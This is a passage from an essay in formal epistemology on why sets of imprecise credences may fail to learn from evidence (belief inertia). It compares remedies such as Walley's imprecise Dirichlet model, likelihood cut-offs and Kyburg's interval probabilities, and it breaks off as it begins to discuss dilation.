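Uniform merging guarantees a time by which all the priors in a set nearly agree, but it puts no limit on how late that time is. Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, remark that the short run is often of greater interest than the limit. Suppose two Beta priors are each worth N imaginary tosses, and their probabilities for heads on the next toss start 0.8 apart. After n real tosses, the gap is 0.8 × N / (N + n). For Beta(100,000, 900,000) and Beta(900,000, 100,000), N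 is a million, so the gap is 0.799 after a thousand tosses, 0.4 after a million and 0.008 after 99 million.

Ann's wait was far shorter, even when she gave the biased coin only one chance in a million, but Beta(100,000, 900,000) gives biases near 0.7 a much smaller probability, roughly e^(−794,000). The prior rules out no bias, so it meets the theorem's conditions. For any number of tosses, some set of priors with two extreme points satisfies every condition and is still almost as wide after those tosses as it was at the start.

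In Caprio and Gong's version of Jeffrey's rule, the agent chooses a function β(n) that sets the weight on prior opinion. The new probability of each E is β(n) times the old one plus (1 − β(n)) times a figure based on observed frequencies. Caprio and Gong prove that the agent's opinion converges if β(n) goes to 0, but the agent decides how quickly β(n) shrinks.

Some convergence results assume that credences narrow instead of showing that evidence narrows them. Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, proves that an imprecise representation of belief becomes a single probability function under certain conditions, one of which is that the width goes to 0 for all events. Jah also compares two programs that estimate an object's orbit from measurements over two simulated days. Both ended with errors of about one metre, but the program that keeps a record of its own imprecision had a width measure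 of about 0.8 throughout, so an estimate can become accurate while the beliefs behind it stay imprecise.

### Who can rely on these results

An agent can rely on uniform merging if her credal set is finite, or lies inside a set with finitely many extreme points, and its members agree about which events have probability 0. Stewart and Nielsen discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi's proposal that a group with a few differing opinions, such as a committee, start with all the weighted averages of those opinions, so as not to prejudge the dispute, and then update on evidence. The theorem supports his expectation that the evidence will narrow the set. If some members have ruled out what others allow, Cisewski and colleagues suggest that each give a little weight to everyone else's prior. If Ann had excluded the biased coin, a mixture of 99% her own prior and 1% Bob's would be enough. But she would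 be changing her mind before seeing any evidence, and nothing obliges her to.

Schervish and Seidenfeld point out that the agent's credences will still converge even if she adopts a different member of her updated set each day. Stewart and Nielsen are less impressed by this, since any sequence of credences that is within 1/n of a convergent one at each step n also converges, whether or not it comes from a sensible rule.

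Economists have a similar result for cautious decision makers. In one common model, an agent values a bet at its lowest expected value across many probability functions, after adding a penalty to each expected value that is larger the less plausible she finds the function. Bier and Engelage (2010), in *Merging of Opinions under Uncertainty*, show that such agents eventually behave like ordinary maximisers of expected utility who know the true distribution, so their assessments of risk converge. But this can't hold for every set of priors. Suppose an agent uses no penalties, and her set is the panel in which each forecaster singles out one toss. However many tosses she had seen, she would pay at most 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads, and would sell one for no less than 0.75.

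The guarantee is also still only about what the members themselves expect. In *Essays on Learning and Induction*, Nielsen (2019) examines when a Bayesian's credences converge on an actual stream of evidence, not just with probability 1. They do so exactly when the prior probabilities of the things she learns all stay above some fixed positive number. Ordinary coin tossing violates this requirement, because the probability of any exact record of n tosses shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Nielsen expects many people to find the requirement unacceptable.

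The theorem doesn't cover larger sets, but some of them still become precise. The family of all Beta priors worth exactly ten tosses, with initial probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, has infinitely many extreme points, yet after n tosses its width for the next toss is 8 / (10 + n), which shrinks toward zero. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) contains a proof that two priors drawn at random have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation, under what it presents as a very unrestrictive definition of "random". This may matter less for a single agent, since she chooses the members of her credal set to fit what she knows rather than drawing them at random. But an agent who knows nothing about a coin has no obvious reason to exclude priors worth more than ten tosses, or more than a million.

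## Why can a set that admits every prior learn nothing?

An agent who knows nothing about a coin might exclude no prior. Her credal set is then vacuous, meaning it contains every probability function on the events in question. Before any tosses, her credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1.

This set includes the "anti-inductive" priors that Bradley (2022) describes in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, on which heads makes tails more likely on the next toss. Suppose a coin will be tossed twice, and a prior gives probability 0.49 to heads then tails, 0.49 to tails then heads, and 0.01 each to two heads and two tails. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on either toss, but if the first toss lands heads, its probability for heads on the second falls to 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The probability axioms allow this prior, and they also allow one that gives 0.49 each to two heads and two tails and 0.01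 to each mixed sequence, in which case the probability rises to 0.98. Other priors give every other value from 0 to 1, so after one head the set's range for heads on the next toss is still 0 to 1.

The same thing happens with any evidence. Let E be something the agent might learn, and let q be any probability function that gives E probability 1. The vacuous set already contains q, and conditioning q on E leaves it unchanged, so the updated set contains every function that gives E probability 1. The agent is now certain of E and whatever it entails, but her credence in every proposition that E leaves open still ranges from 0 to 1. After a million coin tosses, she would know how each one landed, but her credence that the next will land heads would still range from 0 to 1.

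The case for such a set rests on symmetry. As with the third urn, spreading credence evenly gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. An agent with no reason to prefer one division might want credences that don't depend on how she labels or groups the possibilities. Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda proved that the vacuous set is the only coherent credal set that meets this requirement for every relabelling and regrouping. Bradley concludes that the requirement is too strong for anyone who wants to learn. He doesn't consider the vacuous set's inertia a defect, because an agent who has no idea how two propositions are related has no reason to let one affect her credence in the other.

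### Priors that can all learn

Someone watching repeated tosses of one coin knows enough to drop the anti-inductive priors and keep only those that move towards the observed share of heads. If she keeps every Beta prior, she has a near-ignorance set. Each member is an ordinary prior that can learn, but together their probabilities for heads on the next toss range from 0 to 1. The set is not vacuous. For example, no member gives a probability above 1/2 to the next two tosses landing one head and one tail, because a coin with bias p does that with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 1/2.

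The table shows what four members of this set predict for the next toss if every toss so far has landed heads.

| Tosses, all heads | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1,000) | Beta(1, 1,000,000) | Beta(1, 1,000,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.500 |

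The values in each column rise towards 1, so each prior learns. After 1,000 heads in a row, for example, the probability of heads under Beta(1, 1,000,000) has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. But the values in each row fall towards 0 from left to right, and the set contains priors far beyond the last column, so the range of probabilities for heads on the next toss is still 0 to 1. Even after those 1,000 heads, a ticket that costs 0.01 and pays 1 if the next toss lands heads would be worth buying under some priors in the agent's set but not under others.

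No record of tosses narrows the set's range of credences, because nothing limits how many imaginary tosses a prior in the set may be worth. However long the record is, the set contains priors worth so many tosses that the record hardly moves them, and these priors can start at any value between 0 and 1. The credences after the record therefore still include every value between 0 and 1. For example, a prior that starts at 0.23 and is worth 10,000 tosses gives a credence of exactly 0.3 after the thousand heads.

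This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. All Beta priors give probability 0 to the same events, so each member of the set gives probability 1 to its merging with any other member. Any two columns in the table also end up close together. The predictions of Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 1,000,000) come within 0.01 of each other after about 99 million heads, and those of Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 1,000,000,000) after about 99 billion. But no number of heads is enough for every pair, so the set as a whole never merges uniformly. Similarly, Bradley points out that each prior will almost surely converge on the coin's real chance of heads, but the set will not.

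### Joyce's coin

James Joyce, whose defence of imprecise credences rests on respect for the evidence, saw this problem and accepted it. His example is a coin of unknown bias. In Vallinder's reconstruction, the agent starts with every possible distribution over the biases, since her evidence excludes none of them, so her credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1. She then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, which looks like excellent evidence that the coin is nearly fair, but her credence still ranges from 0 to 1.

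Joyce replies, "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". He argues that to learn, one must already have views about how the data should change one's beliefs, and this agent has none.

That describes the agent with the vacuous set, since some members of that set treat heads as a reason to expect tails, but it doesn't quite describe the agent with the coin. If a distribution over biases has variance v and gives heads a probability of m, then after one head the probability becomes m + v/m. Variance is never negative, so no member of her set lowers its credence in heads after seeing heads, and any member that is unsure of the bias raises it. Vallinder defines an agent as determinately regarding evidence as favouring a proposition when every function in her set raises its credence in that proposition. By this test, Joyce's agent regards heads as evidence for more heads and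 is undecided only about how strong the evidence is. That indecision is enough to keep her range where it was.

Roger White turned such cases into an objection to imprecise credences. Under his chance grounding thesis, an agent may have a precise credence only if she knows the relevant chance. Otherwise her credence should cover every chance that her evidence leaves open. Once a coin has landed both heads and tails, every bias strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible, however many tosses follow, so the agent's credence in heads must keep covering that whole range. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents White and Vallinder as arguing from inertia that imprecise credences conflict with evidentialism, the thesis that our beliefs should reflect only our evidence. This is awkward for the view, since its main appeal was that it respected the evidence.

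Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, adds that a credence range from 0 to 1 conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. Suppose an agent knows that 99 of the 100 marbles in one urn are green, and knows nothing about the contents of a second urn. It seems she should be more confident of drawing green from the first. But if her credence in drawing green from the second ranges from 0 to 1, some functions in her set give that draw a probability above 0.99. On the usual reading of credal sets, she is more confident of one proposition than of another only if every function in her set gives it a higher probability, so she is not more confident of drawing green from the first urn.

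### From one coin to almost every belief

Joyce could say that coins of wholly unknown bias are rare, and that occasionally failing to learn is acceptable for the sake of being honest about ignorance. Vallinder aims to rule out that defence by showing that an agent who follows Joyce's principles will be unable to learn about nearly everything.

Vallinder begins with the principle behind the coin case, which he calls the evidence grounding thesis. On this thesis, a rational agent's credal set contains all and only the probability functions compatible with her total evidence. He assumes that compatibility is objective, so the evidence determines one correct set. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, quotes a similar claim from a defence of imprecise credences, that unspecific evidence calls for the family of all credence functions the evidence does not exclude.

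Vallinder then applies the thesis to an agent with no evidence at all. Nobody has ever been in that position, but the prior set still matters because it represents the agent's ultimate standards for judging evidence. Any credal set she has later comes from conditioning every member of her prior set on everything she has learned. So someone who thinks it irrational to have a precise credence about an urn of unknown contents must also think it irrational to have a prior set that would lead to one.

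Which functions are compatible with no evidence? Vallinder allows several constraints. One is the principal principle, which says that an agent who knows only that the chance of an event is x should have credence x in it. Others require similar deference to experts or to physical symmetries, such as the even weight of a coin. But all of these are conditional. They specify what to believe given some fact about chances, experts or symmetries, and leave open how probable that fact is. If f is a function's distribution over the possible chances x of a proposition P, the principal principle implies

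c(P) = ∫ x f(x) dx

Without evidence, nothing restricts f, so the prior range of c(P) is 0 to 1 for every proposition P that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. A rule that forbids giving probability 0 to anything possible would remove only the two end points.

An agent whose credences initially range from 0 to 1 can still learn if all her priors respond quickly to data. So Vallinder goes through the ways in which Joyce's agent could narrow her range. She could learn that P is true or that it is false. She could learn the chance of P, but people rarely find out a chance directly outside textbooks, and she can't infer one from observed frequencies, because that is what Joyce's agent cannot do. She could reason from the symmetry of a coin, but only if she already knew that its size and the time of day don't affect how it lands. That knowledge comes from physical theories, in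 which her credence also ranges from 0 to 1. She could defer to an expert, but an expert with a precise credence either has observed whether P is true or has gone beyond the evidence herself. The agent would also need a reason to think this person is an expert, and her credence in that also ranges from 0 to 1.

He concludes that a rational agent's credence in a proposition will range from 0 to 1 unless her evidence logically entails that the proposition is true or that it is false. He calls this global belief inertia. His argument is more about what happens in practice than a theorem, since an agent who somehow learned that a coin's chance of heads was 0.6 would be an exception. But the exceptions are so few that the view would rule out most ordinary learning from experience. Every member of the set still agrees on some comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more likely than five,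 but not on most of the comparisons people make every day.

A defender of the imprecise view might answer that precise Bayesians have the same problem, because Beta(1, 1,000,000) is a coherent prior and someone who adopted it would learn almost nothing from a thousand tosses. Vallinder gives two reasons why the imprecise view is worse off. Permissive precise Bayesians only allow people to adopt a stubborn prior, while the evidence grounding thesis requires them to include every such prior in their set. And a person with a single stubborn Beta prior will eventually get close to the truth, but the set never will.

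### What makes a prior compatible with the evidence?

The argument depends on a very broad reading of "compatible", which a defender of imprecise credences may not have to accept.

Joyce thought White's version of the principle, which requires a credence to cover every chance the evidence leaves open, was too strict. In Joyce's urn of paired coins, every bias is possible, yet the credence in heads on the first toss should be exactly 0.5. Vallinder repairs the principle by requiring only that each credence function's distribution over the chances satisfy the constraints the evidence imposes, such as the symmetry of the pairs. This gives the right answer for the urn but doesn't help with Joyce's coin, where the agent has no such constraints.

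It also gives strange results outside games of chance, as Vallinder points out. His friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that Jakob will eat phaal tonight seems too low, and 0.9 seems too high. But Vallinder knows no chances here, and both values are logically consistent with everything he knows. If his evidence rules them out, a credence function can be incompatible with the evidence without contradicting it.

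In the coin case, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is about one in a thousand under Beta(1, 1) and about 10^(−3,433) under Beta(1, 1,000,000). That result strongly favors the first prior, but conditioning every member of the set also keeps the second, however badly it predicted the evidence. To remove the second prior, one must either change that rule or exclude the prior before the first toss, when by assumption there is no evidence against it.

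Vallinder considers the possibility that it is a basic fact, not explained by any evidence, that some priors are irrational. Many precise Bayesians already think so. An imprecise Bayesian could say the same about sets of priors, and hold that evidence supports a credal set when conditioning a rational prior set on that evidence produces it. Vallinder doesn't claim to refute this, but he replies that Joyce criticised precise Bayesians for relying on such facts, and that a defender would still have to show that no rational prior set leads to widespread inertia.

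Another possibility is that compatibility depends partly on the agent's judgement. Joyce's wording suggests this, since he describes the members of the set as functions that the agent takes to be compatible with her evidence. She could then leave out the stubborn priors because she finds them unreasonable. But two agents with the same evidence could then have very different ranges, and a precise Bayesian could ask why agents may choose a set but not a single function.

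The intuition in favour of imprecision also doesn't settle how imprecise credences should be. It seems clear that nobody today has evidence for a precise credence that Paris will get four millimetres of rain on 3 April 2237. But nobody has evidence for a range one millionth wide around that credence either. So the objection must be to any credence that is too precise for the evidence, including narrow ranges, and Vallinder argues that nobody has explained what "too precise" means in a way that gives a single right answer.

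His argument therefore works against anyone who holds that the evidence alone fixes the credal set and that only contradiction, or a known fact about chances, can remove a function from it. He accepts that it doesn't work against imprecise credences in general. It seems to me the case of Jakob's dinner already gives a defender good reason to reject the generous reading, whatever one thinks about coins. But rejecting it means admitting that, before the evidence comes in, an agent needs some opinions about which priors are reasonable, and Joyce's objection to the principle of indifference was that it made people act on information they didn't have.

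### Does it matter which comes first?

So far the agent has known from the start which propositions she has credences about. But people also come to consider possibilities that had never occurred to them, which philosophers call awareness growth. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia could make an agent's beliefs depend on whether she received her evidence before or after her awareness grew. Xu finds this hard to accept, since two people with the same evidence and the same awareness could then believe different things only because one gained the evidence first and the other gained the awareness first.

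Suppose Eve has no evidence about a coin when she first considers whether its next toss will land heads, so she gives heads the widest possible range, from 0 to 1. She then sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, but her range stays the same because her set contains every Beta prior. Fay sees the same results while checking a recording for faults, without ever having considered the next toss. When she does consider it, she already has this evidence, and it would be natural for her to settle on a narrow range around 0.7. The two women now have the same evidence about the same question, but Eve is far more uncertain than Fay.

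The usual rule for awareness growth doesn't prevent this. Under the rule, as the philosophers Steele and Stefansson describe it, becoming aware of something new should not change the relative probabilities of the propositions one had already considered. They argue that rationality doesn't always require this. Even when the rule applies, it doesn't specify what credence Fay should give to a proposition she has only just thought of.

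An evidentialist of the kind Vallinder criticises could deny that Fay is allowed to settle near 0.7. If her credal set must contain every function compatible with her evidence, it must contain the stubborn priors, updated on the thousand tosses, and her range should be 0 to 1 like Eve's. But Fay would then learn as little from the tosses as Eve did. If Fay's narrow range is reasonable, Eve seems to be worse off only because she asked the question earlier.

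## Which restrictions let an ignorant agent learn, and what do they cost?

Eve's range never narrows because her set puts no limit on how many imaginary tosses a prior may be worth. The most direct remedy is to impose one.

### A limit on stubbornness

Walley, in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, considers someone who must predict the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. His solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, is a set of priors that are all worth the same number of imaginary observations, s, but divide them among the colours in every possible way. Dirichlet distributions extend Beta distributions to more than two outcomes, so for a coin the set contains every Beta(a, b) with a + b = s. After h heads in n tosses, the credence in heads on the next toss ranges from

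h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s)

The lower end of the interval comes from priors that start near 0 and the upper end from priors that start near 1. The width is therefore s / (n + s), however the tosses land.

| Tosses | Width, s = 2 | Width, s = 100 | Width, s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.999 |
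| 1,000,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The agent starts out as ignorant about the next toss as Eve, but she still learns. Bradley uses this to argue that excluding priors that start near 0 or 1, as several philosophers have suggested, isn't enough to prevent inertia and, for the coin, isn't necessary. It isn't enough because a stubborn prior can start anywhere. Bradley's own set contains every Beta prior that carries the weight of at most a fixed number of tosses, and it has the same range as Walley's because the priors with the most weight determine both ends.

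The model also avoids the problem that the principle of indifference had with the third urn. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses the example of six draws from a bag: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. A traditional rule adds one imaginary marble to each category. If the agent sorts marbles into red and not red, the probability of red on the next draw is 2/8, or 0.25. If she sorts them into blue, green, red and other, it is 2/10, or 0.2. With s = 2, the imprecise model gives a range of 0.125 to 0.375 under both classifications.

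Bradley reports a general result of this kind by Gert de Cooman, Jasper De Bock and Márcio Alves Diniz. No single probability function is unaffected by every relabelling and merging of categories, but the imprecise Dirichlet model is, whatever the value of s. Its set of priors is symmetrical even though the individual priors are not, because for each one that favours red, another favours blue to the same degree. In exchange, Bradley accepts a weaker standard of coherence. On de Finetti's standard, an agent must be willing to take one side of a bet at almost any price. Bradley's agent may refuse both sides, and before the first toss she refuses every bet on heads.

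### What justifies the choice of s?

According to Bernard, as s approaches 0, a single head makes the agent practically certain that the coin always lands heads, and as s grows without limit, she never learns anything. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. For a coin, this range covers the well-known precise priors of Wilfred Perks and Harold Jeffreys, each worth one toss, and the uniform prior, worth two. But these priors differ more as the number of categories grows. With a hundred colours, Perks's prior is still worth one draw, while Jeffreys's is worth 50 and the uniform prior 100.

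Bradley treats the limit on s as a matter of attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how readily an agent draws conclusions. The agent can set the limit by asking how confident she would want to be, at minimum, after seeing certain evidence. If ten heads in ten tosses should bring her credence in another head to at least 0.8, then 10 / (10 + s) must be at least 0.8, so s can't exceed 2.5. If she only requires 0.5, s can be as high as 10. This makes the choice easier to understand, but the evidence still doesn't determine it.

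Evidence about other coins could help. Someone who had tossed hundreds of coins from the same mint would know how much their biases vary, and so how many tosses a reasonable prior for the next one should be worth. But the agent in the example has no such evidence, and even if she did, she would need opinions about how to learn about one coin from another.

### Where the limit fails

Rinard argues against imprecise credences using an urn that contains either only green marbles or exactly one green marble in ten. Here a prior is just a credence that all the marbles are green, so there is no number of imaginary tosses to limit. If the agent's set contains every credence strictly between 0 and 1, drawing green marbles never narrows it. Only a floor on the starting credences helps, as with the biased coin.

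*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that her evidence doesn't determine where the floor should be. This is true, but the choice makes little difference once she starts drawing, since each green marble multiplies the odds that all are green by ten. With a floor of one in a million, nine green marbles bring every member to at least 0.999. With a floor of one in a trillion, it takes fifteen.

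With some very wide sets of priors, including the imprecise Dirichlet model, an agent learns nothing from readings that might be mistaken, as Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani showed in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (2005). Suppose s = 2 and the agent reads two tosses as heads. If her readings are infallible, her credence in heads on the next toss ranges from 0.5 to 1. If they are even slightly fallible, it still ranges from 0 to 1, because the set includes priors that make tails so probable that every reading of heads is almost certainly an error.

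In one of their examples, the observer misreads each outcome 20 per cent of the time and records one outcome 12 times and the other 23 times. A prior that gave the first outcome a probability of 0.99999 ends up giving it about 0.34. Only priors that started closer to 1 end up higher, but they extend the range up to 1. If the agent also excluded extreme starting values, she could learn from enough readings, so with fallible observations she has to choose two limits.

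Even with perfect observation, the model can leave some predictions almost completely open. After 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses, with s = 2, the credence in another head ranges from 0.998 to 1, but the credence that the next million tosses will all land heads ranges from about one in a million to 1. The agent's credence is precise enough for most bets on the next toss, but it gives no useful guidance on whether the coin will ever land tails.

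### Dropping priors that predicted badly

All these limits exclude priors before any evidence arrives, but the agent could instead use the evidence to exclude them. She would find the member that gave the evidence the highest probability, discard every member that gave it less than some fraction c of that, and condition the rest. This is the maximum likelihood rule if c is 1, and conditioning every member if c is 0. Bradley mentions work by Marco Cattaneo as the basis for another remedy, but does not develop it.

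Suppose an agent starts with the set of all Beta priors, uses c = 0.1, and sees 1,000 heads in a row. Some of the priors gave this record a probability of nearly 1, so the agent discards every prior that gave it less than 0.1, such as Beta(1, 1,000,000). A Beta prior's credence in heads never falls after a head, so the probability it gave to the whole record is at most its current credence raised to the power of 1,000. Every remaining prior must therefore now have a credence in heads of at least 0.1^(1/1,000), or about 0.998. If the agent had conditioned every prior without discarding any, its credences would still range from 0 to 1.

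The cut-off removes priors that predicted the record badly, and these aren't always the stubborn ones. A prior with the weight of a trillion tosses stays in the set if it started at 0.999, because it gave the record a probability of 0.37. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is easily moved by evidence, but the cut-off removes it because it gave the record a probability of only 1/1,001.

If 70 per cent of the tosses land heads, the cut-off leaves an interval about 0.56 wide after 10 tosses, 0.20 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. The interval narrows much more slowly than in Walley's model with s = 2, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses.

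As with the maximum likelihood rule, the result depends on how the agent divides the evidence. If she applies the cut-off after each toss, looking only at how well the members predicted that toss, any prior that started at 0.1 or above survives a thousand heads in a row, however stubborn it is, because it always gave heads at least a tenth of the probability that the best member gave. Her range is then 0.1 to 1. If she applies the cut-off once to all thousand tosses together, her range is 0.998 to 1.

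She can avoid this by going back to her original set of priors each time and scoring every member on the whole record. Priors she has dropped may then return. For example, after four heads she drops a prior that puts nearly all its weight on the coin being fair, because it gave the record a probability of only 0.0625. If the next four tosses are all tails, that prior returns to the set.

Scoring the whole record doesn't protect her from a sure loss. Suppose a doctor has two models of a patient, and each gives a disease a probability of 0.5. In the first, a positive test result has probability 0.95, and the disease has probability 0.52 after a positive result and 0.12 after a negative one. The second is the same with positive and negative swapped. With c = 0.1, the doctor keeps only the first model if the test is positive and only the second if it is negative. Either way, her credence in the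 disease rises from exactly 0.5 to exactly 0.52.

Both she and a bookmaker can foresee this. Before the test, she is willing to sell for 50.50 a ticket that pays 100 if the patient has the disease. Afterwards, whatever the result, she is willing to buy it back for 51.50. If she had conditioned both models, she would have had a range of 0.12 to 0.52 and no reason to buy the ticket back.

A cut-off can also discard the truth. If a set contains just two hypotheses, the true one and a rival, the martingale argument behind merging shows that the chance the record will ever favour the rival by ten to one is at most one in ten. There is no such limit for the set of all Beta priors, because it always includes one that fits the record closely. A fair coin has a one in sixteen chance of landing heads on all of its first four tosses, and that record is enough to dismiss every member that was practically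 certain the coin was fair. If the tosses go on forever, a fixed cut-off is sure to exclude those members again and again.

### Requirements on the set as a whole

Joyce suggested that agents could make sure they learn by removing "pigheaded" and "extremist" members from the set. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, thinks it is a mistake to look for the fault in individual members. She calls a requirement pointwise if you can check it one member at a time, and global otherwise. For example, an order to a marching band to spread out and fill a football field is global, because no single musician could obey it.

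Moss argues that the ban on inertia is a global requirement and needs no deeper justification. Many philosophers already think that a rational agent with precise credences should not give probability 0 to anything that might be true, because no evidence could then change her mind. Moss cites the advice of Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage to keep the mind "open, or at least ajar". An agent should be able to gain and lose confidence in response to evidence, and she should also be able to stop suspending judgement. If openness to evidence is a basic requirement on precise credences, Moss sees no reason why it must be derived from something else for imprecise ones.

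Bradley replies that for Beta priors, Moss's requirement amounts to a limit on how many tosses a prior may be worth, which one can check for each prior in the set separately. This is true of any particular limit, such as 100 tosses, but the requirement that there be some limit applies to the set as a whole. Each Beta prior is worth a finite number of tosses and would pass on its own, but the set of all Beta priors fails.

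The requirement is also weak. A set of priors that carry as much weight as a trillion tosses satisfies it, because the agent would eventually learn, though not in any human lifetime. Moss says she is defending imprecise credences against objections, and her argument does that, since it shows that a defender can consistently call inert sets irrational. But it doesn't help an agent decide how open-minded to be when choosing among the remaining sets.

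### Credences as vague as the evidence

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, questions whether anyone should take credal sets so literally. He compares a credence to a cloud, which has no exact edge. A range from 0.7 to 0.9 has exact edges, so it is only a model of the credence, as a single number is, though each model captures something useful. When Lyon combined the forecasts of 350 people, giving more weight to those who stated narrower ranges made the combined forecast more accurate. When he used the midpoints of their ranges, it improved by about 5 per cent on a standard measure of error.

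One refinement is to use a fuzzy set, to which each probability function belongs to some degree between 0 and 1. The agent conditions every function and keeps its degree of membership. Suppose Beta priors worth up to 10 tosses belong fully, and a prior worth N > 10 tosses belongs to degree 10/N. At first, every credence in heads belongs fully. After 1,000 heads in a row, only priors worth at least 1,000 tosses can still have a credence of 0.5 or less, so 0.5 now belongs only to degree 0.01, while 0.99 belongs to degree 0.99. The agent has learned something, even though the credences still range from 0 to 1.

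Lyon accepts that this doesn't solve the problem by itself. If every prior belongs fully, 0.5 remains a full member forever. The agent learns only if she gives stubborn priors less weight, and she has no evidence about how much less to give them.

Lyon's own solution assumes, without argument, that a credence should match the character of the evidence, so vague evidence calls for a vague credence. He infers that an agent with no evidence about a proposition should have no credence in it at all, not a credence that ranges from 0 to 1. Eve's mistake would then be having a credence before the first toss. This removes the starting point of Vallinder's argument, a prior set for an agent with no evidence. It also leaves the agent with no set to condition when her first evidence arrives, and Lyon doesn't say what her credence should be after one toss. He concedes that the matching principle needs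 clarifying before it can solve the learning problem.

### Learning without conditioning

*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recommends that evidentialists adopt a theory by the philosopher Henry Kyburg that has no priors and doesn't rely on conditioning. Kyburg treats a probability as the strength of an argument from the evidence to a conclusion. If the evidence is that a bird is a swan and that between 90 and 95 per cent of swans are white, the probability that the bird is white is the interval from 0.90 to 0.95.

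Most things belong to many classes, so Kyburg needs rules for choosing between statistics. If the bird is also an Australian swan, and between 1 and 5 per cent of those are white, the figure for the narrower class replaces the general one. When one interval lies inside another, he uses the narrower one. Another rule favours statistics that reflect more of the evidence.

The preference for narrower intervals prevents inertia. Before any evidence, the agent knows only that the share of heads in a class containing just the next toss must be 0 or 1, so her interval is 0 to 1. Suppose she then sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Standard statistical methods give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.672 to 0.728 for the coin's long-run share of heads. The method produces an interval containing the true share at least about 95 per cent of the time. If that is good enough for her, Kyburg allows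 her to accept provisionally that the share lies between 0.672 and 0.728. This interval is narrower than 0 to 1, so it becomes her credence in heads on the next toss.

Kyburg's theory permits bolder inferences than conditioning does. Suppose someone reliable tells an agent that 90 per cent of the cards in a Tarot deck are Fools, and she knows nothing about how the reader will pick a card. Under Kyburg's rules, her probability that the card will be a Fool changes from the interval 0 to 1 to exactly 0.9. An imprecise Bayesian could also reach 0.9 by assuming that the reader picks at random, but an evidentialist can't assume that without evidence. Kyburg's agent uses the statistic without that assumption until she learns of a reason not to, such as that the reader avoids Fools.

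The paper acknowledges that this boldness has drawbacks. There may be no way of conditioning a probability function that always keeps it inside Kyburg's intervals. The intervals can support coherent bets at any one time, but they are a poor guide to a series of bets as evidence arrives. The agent also has to reconsider all her evidence whenever she learns something new. Finally, some philosophers defend conditioning by arguing that it leads to more accurate credences. If that argument extends to imprecise credences, it would count against Kyburg's rules.

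The theory still requires a choice of confidence level. At 99.9 per cent, the same thousand tosses give a range of about 0.652 to 0.748. The paper suggests that the right level might be fixed or that the context might determine it. But if the context includes how cautious the agent feels, or what is at stake for her, then something other than evidence is shaping her beliefs.

### Does a free choice defeat the case for imprecision?

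A precise Bayesian can argue that the choice of s in Walley's model is arbitrary. Suppose two agents use the model, one with s = 2 and the other with s = 20, and both see seven heads in ten tosses. The first agent's range is 0.583 to 0.75, so she should buy a ticket at 0.55 that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads. The second agent's range is 0.233 to 0.9, which doesn't settle whether she should buy it. Neither can point to any evidence for her value of s, so the first agent seems open to Joyce's own objection to the principle of indifference. If she may choose s without evidence, it is hard to see why someone else may not choose a Beta(1, 1) prior.

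Clinton Castro and Casey Hart make a similar argument against people who believe that evidence allows only one rational response. According to Bradley, they say that someone with this view can't exclude any prior arbitrarily and so must keep every learning prior, including the stubborn ones that cause inertia.

But Walley's model requires a less arbitrary choice. The agent who uses it chooses only how fast to learn, while the agent who adopts Beta(1, 1) also chooses where to start. Walley's agent doesn't have to favour heads or tails, or one way of classifying marbles over another. Her choice also matters less as data accumulate. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range is 0.699 to 0.701 with s = 2 and 0.686 to 0.706 with s = 20, and an agent using either value should buy the ticket at 0.55. Bradley thinks that reasonable people can differ in how cautiously they learn, and that a theory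 which allowed only one level of caution would be too strict.

The second answer is more convincing as a defence of imprecise credences in general, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the evidence alone determines how imprecise they should be. Anyone who adopted imprecise credences because of that claim loses their main reason for using them. Others can still say that a set commits the agent to less than a single prior would. But her choice of s matters most when she has little data, and those are the cases philosophers introduced imprecise credences to handle.

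## How can new evidence make credences less precise?

Belief inertia leaves an agent's range of credence unchanged. Evidence can also widen the range, and sometimes the agent knows in advance that the range will widen whatever the evidence turns out to be, which is called dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, nearly twenty years after the statistician I. J. Good first discussed it in print.

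### A fair coin and an unknown event

Someone tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight. G is the event that a football team she has never heard of won its last match. Every member of her credal set gives heads a probability of 0.5 and treats the coin and the match as independent. Each member gives G a probability p, and the values of p cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A witness who knows both results tells her whether they agree, which they do if the coin landed heads and the team won, or if it landed tails and the team didn't win.

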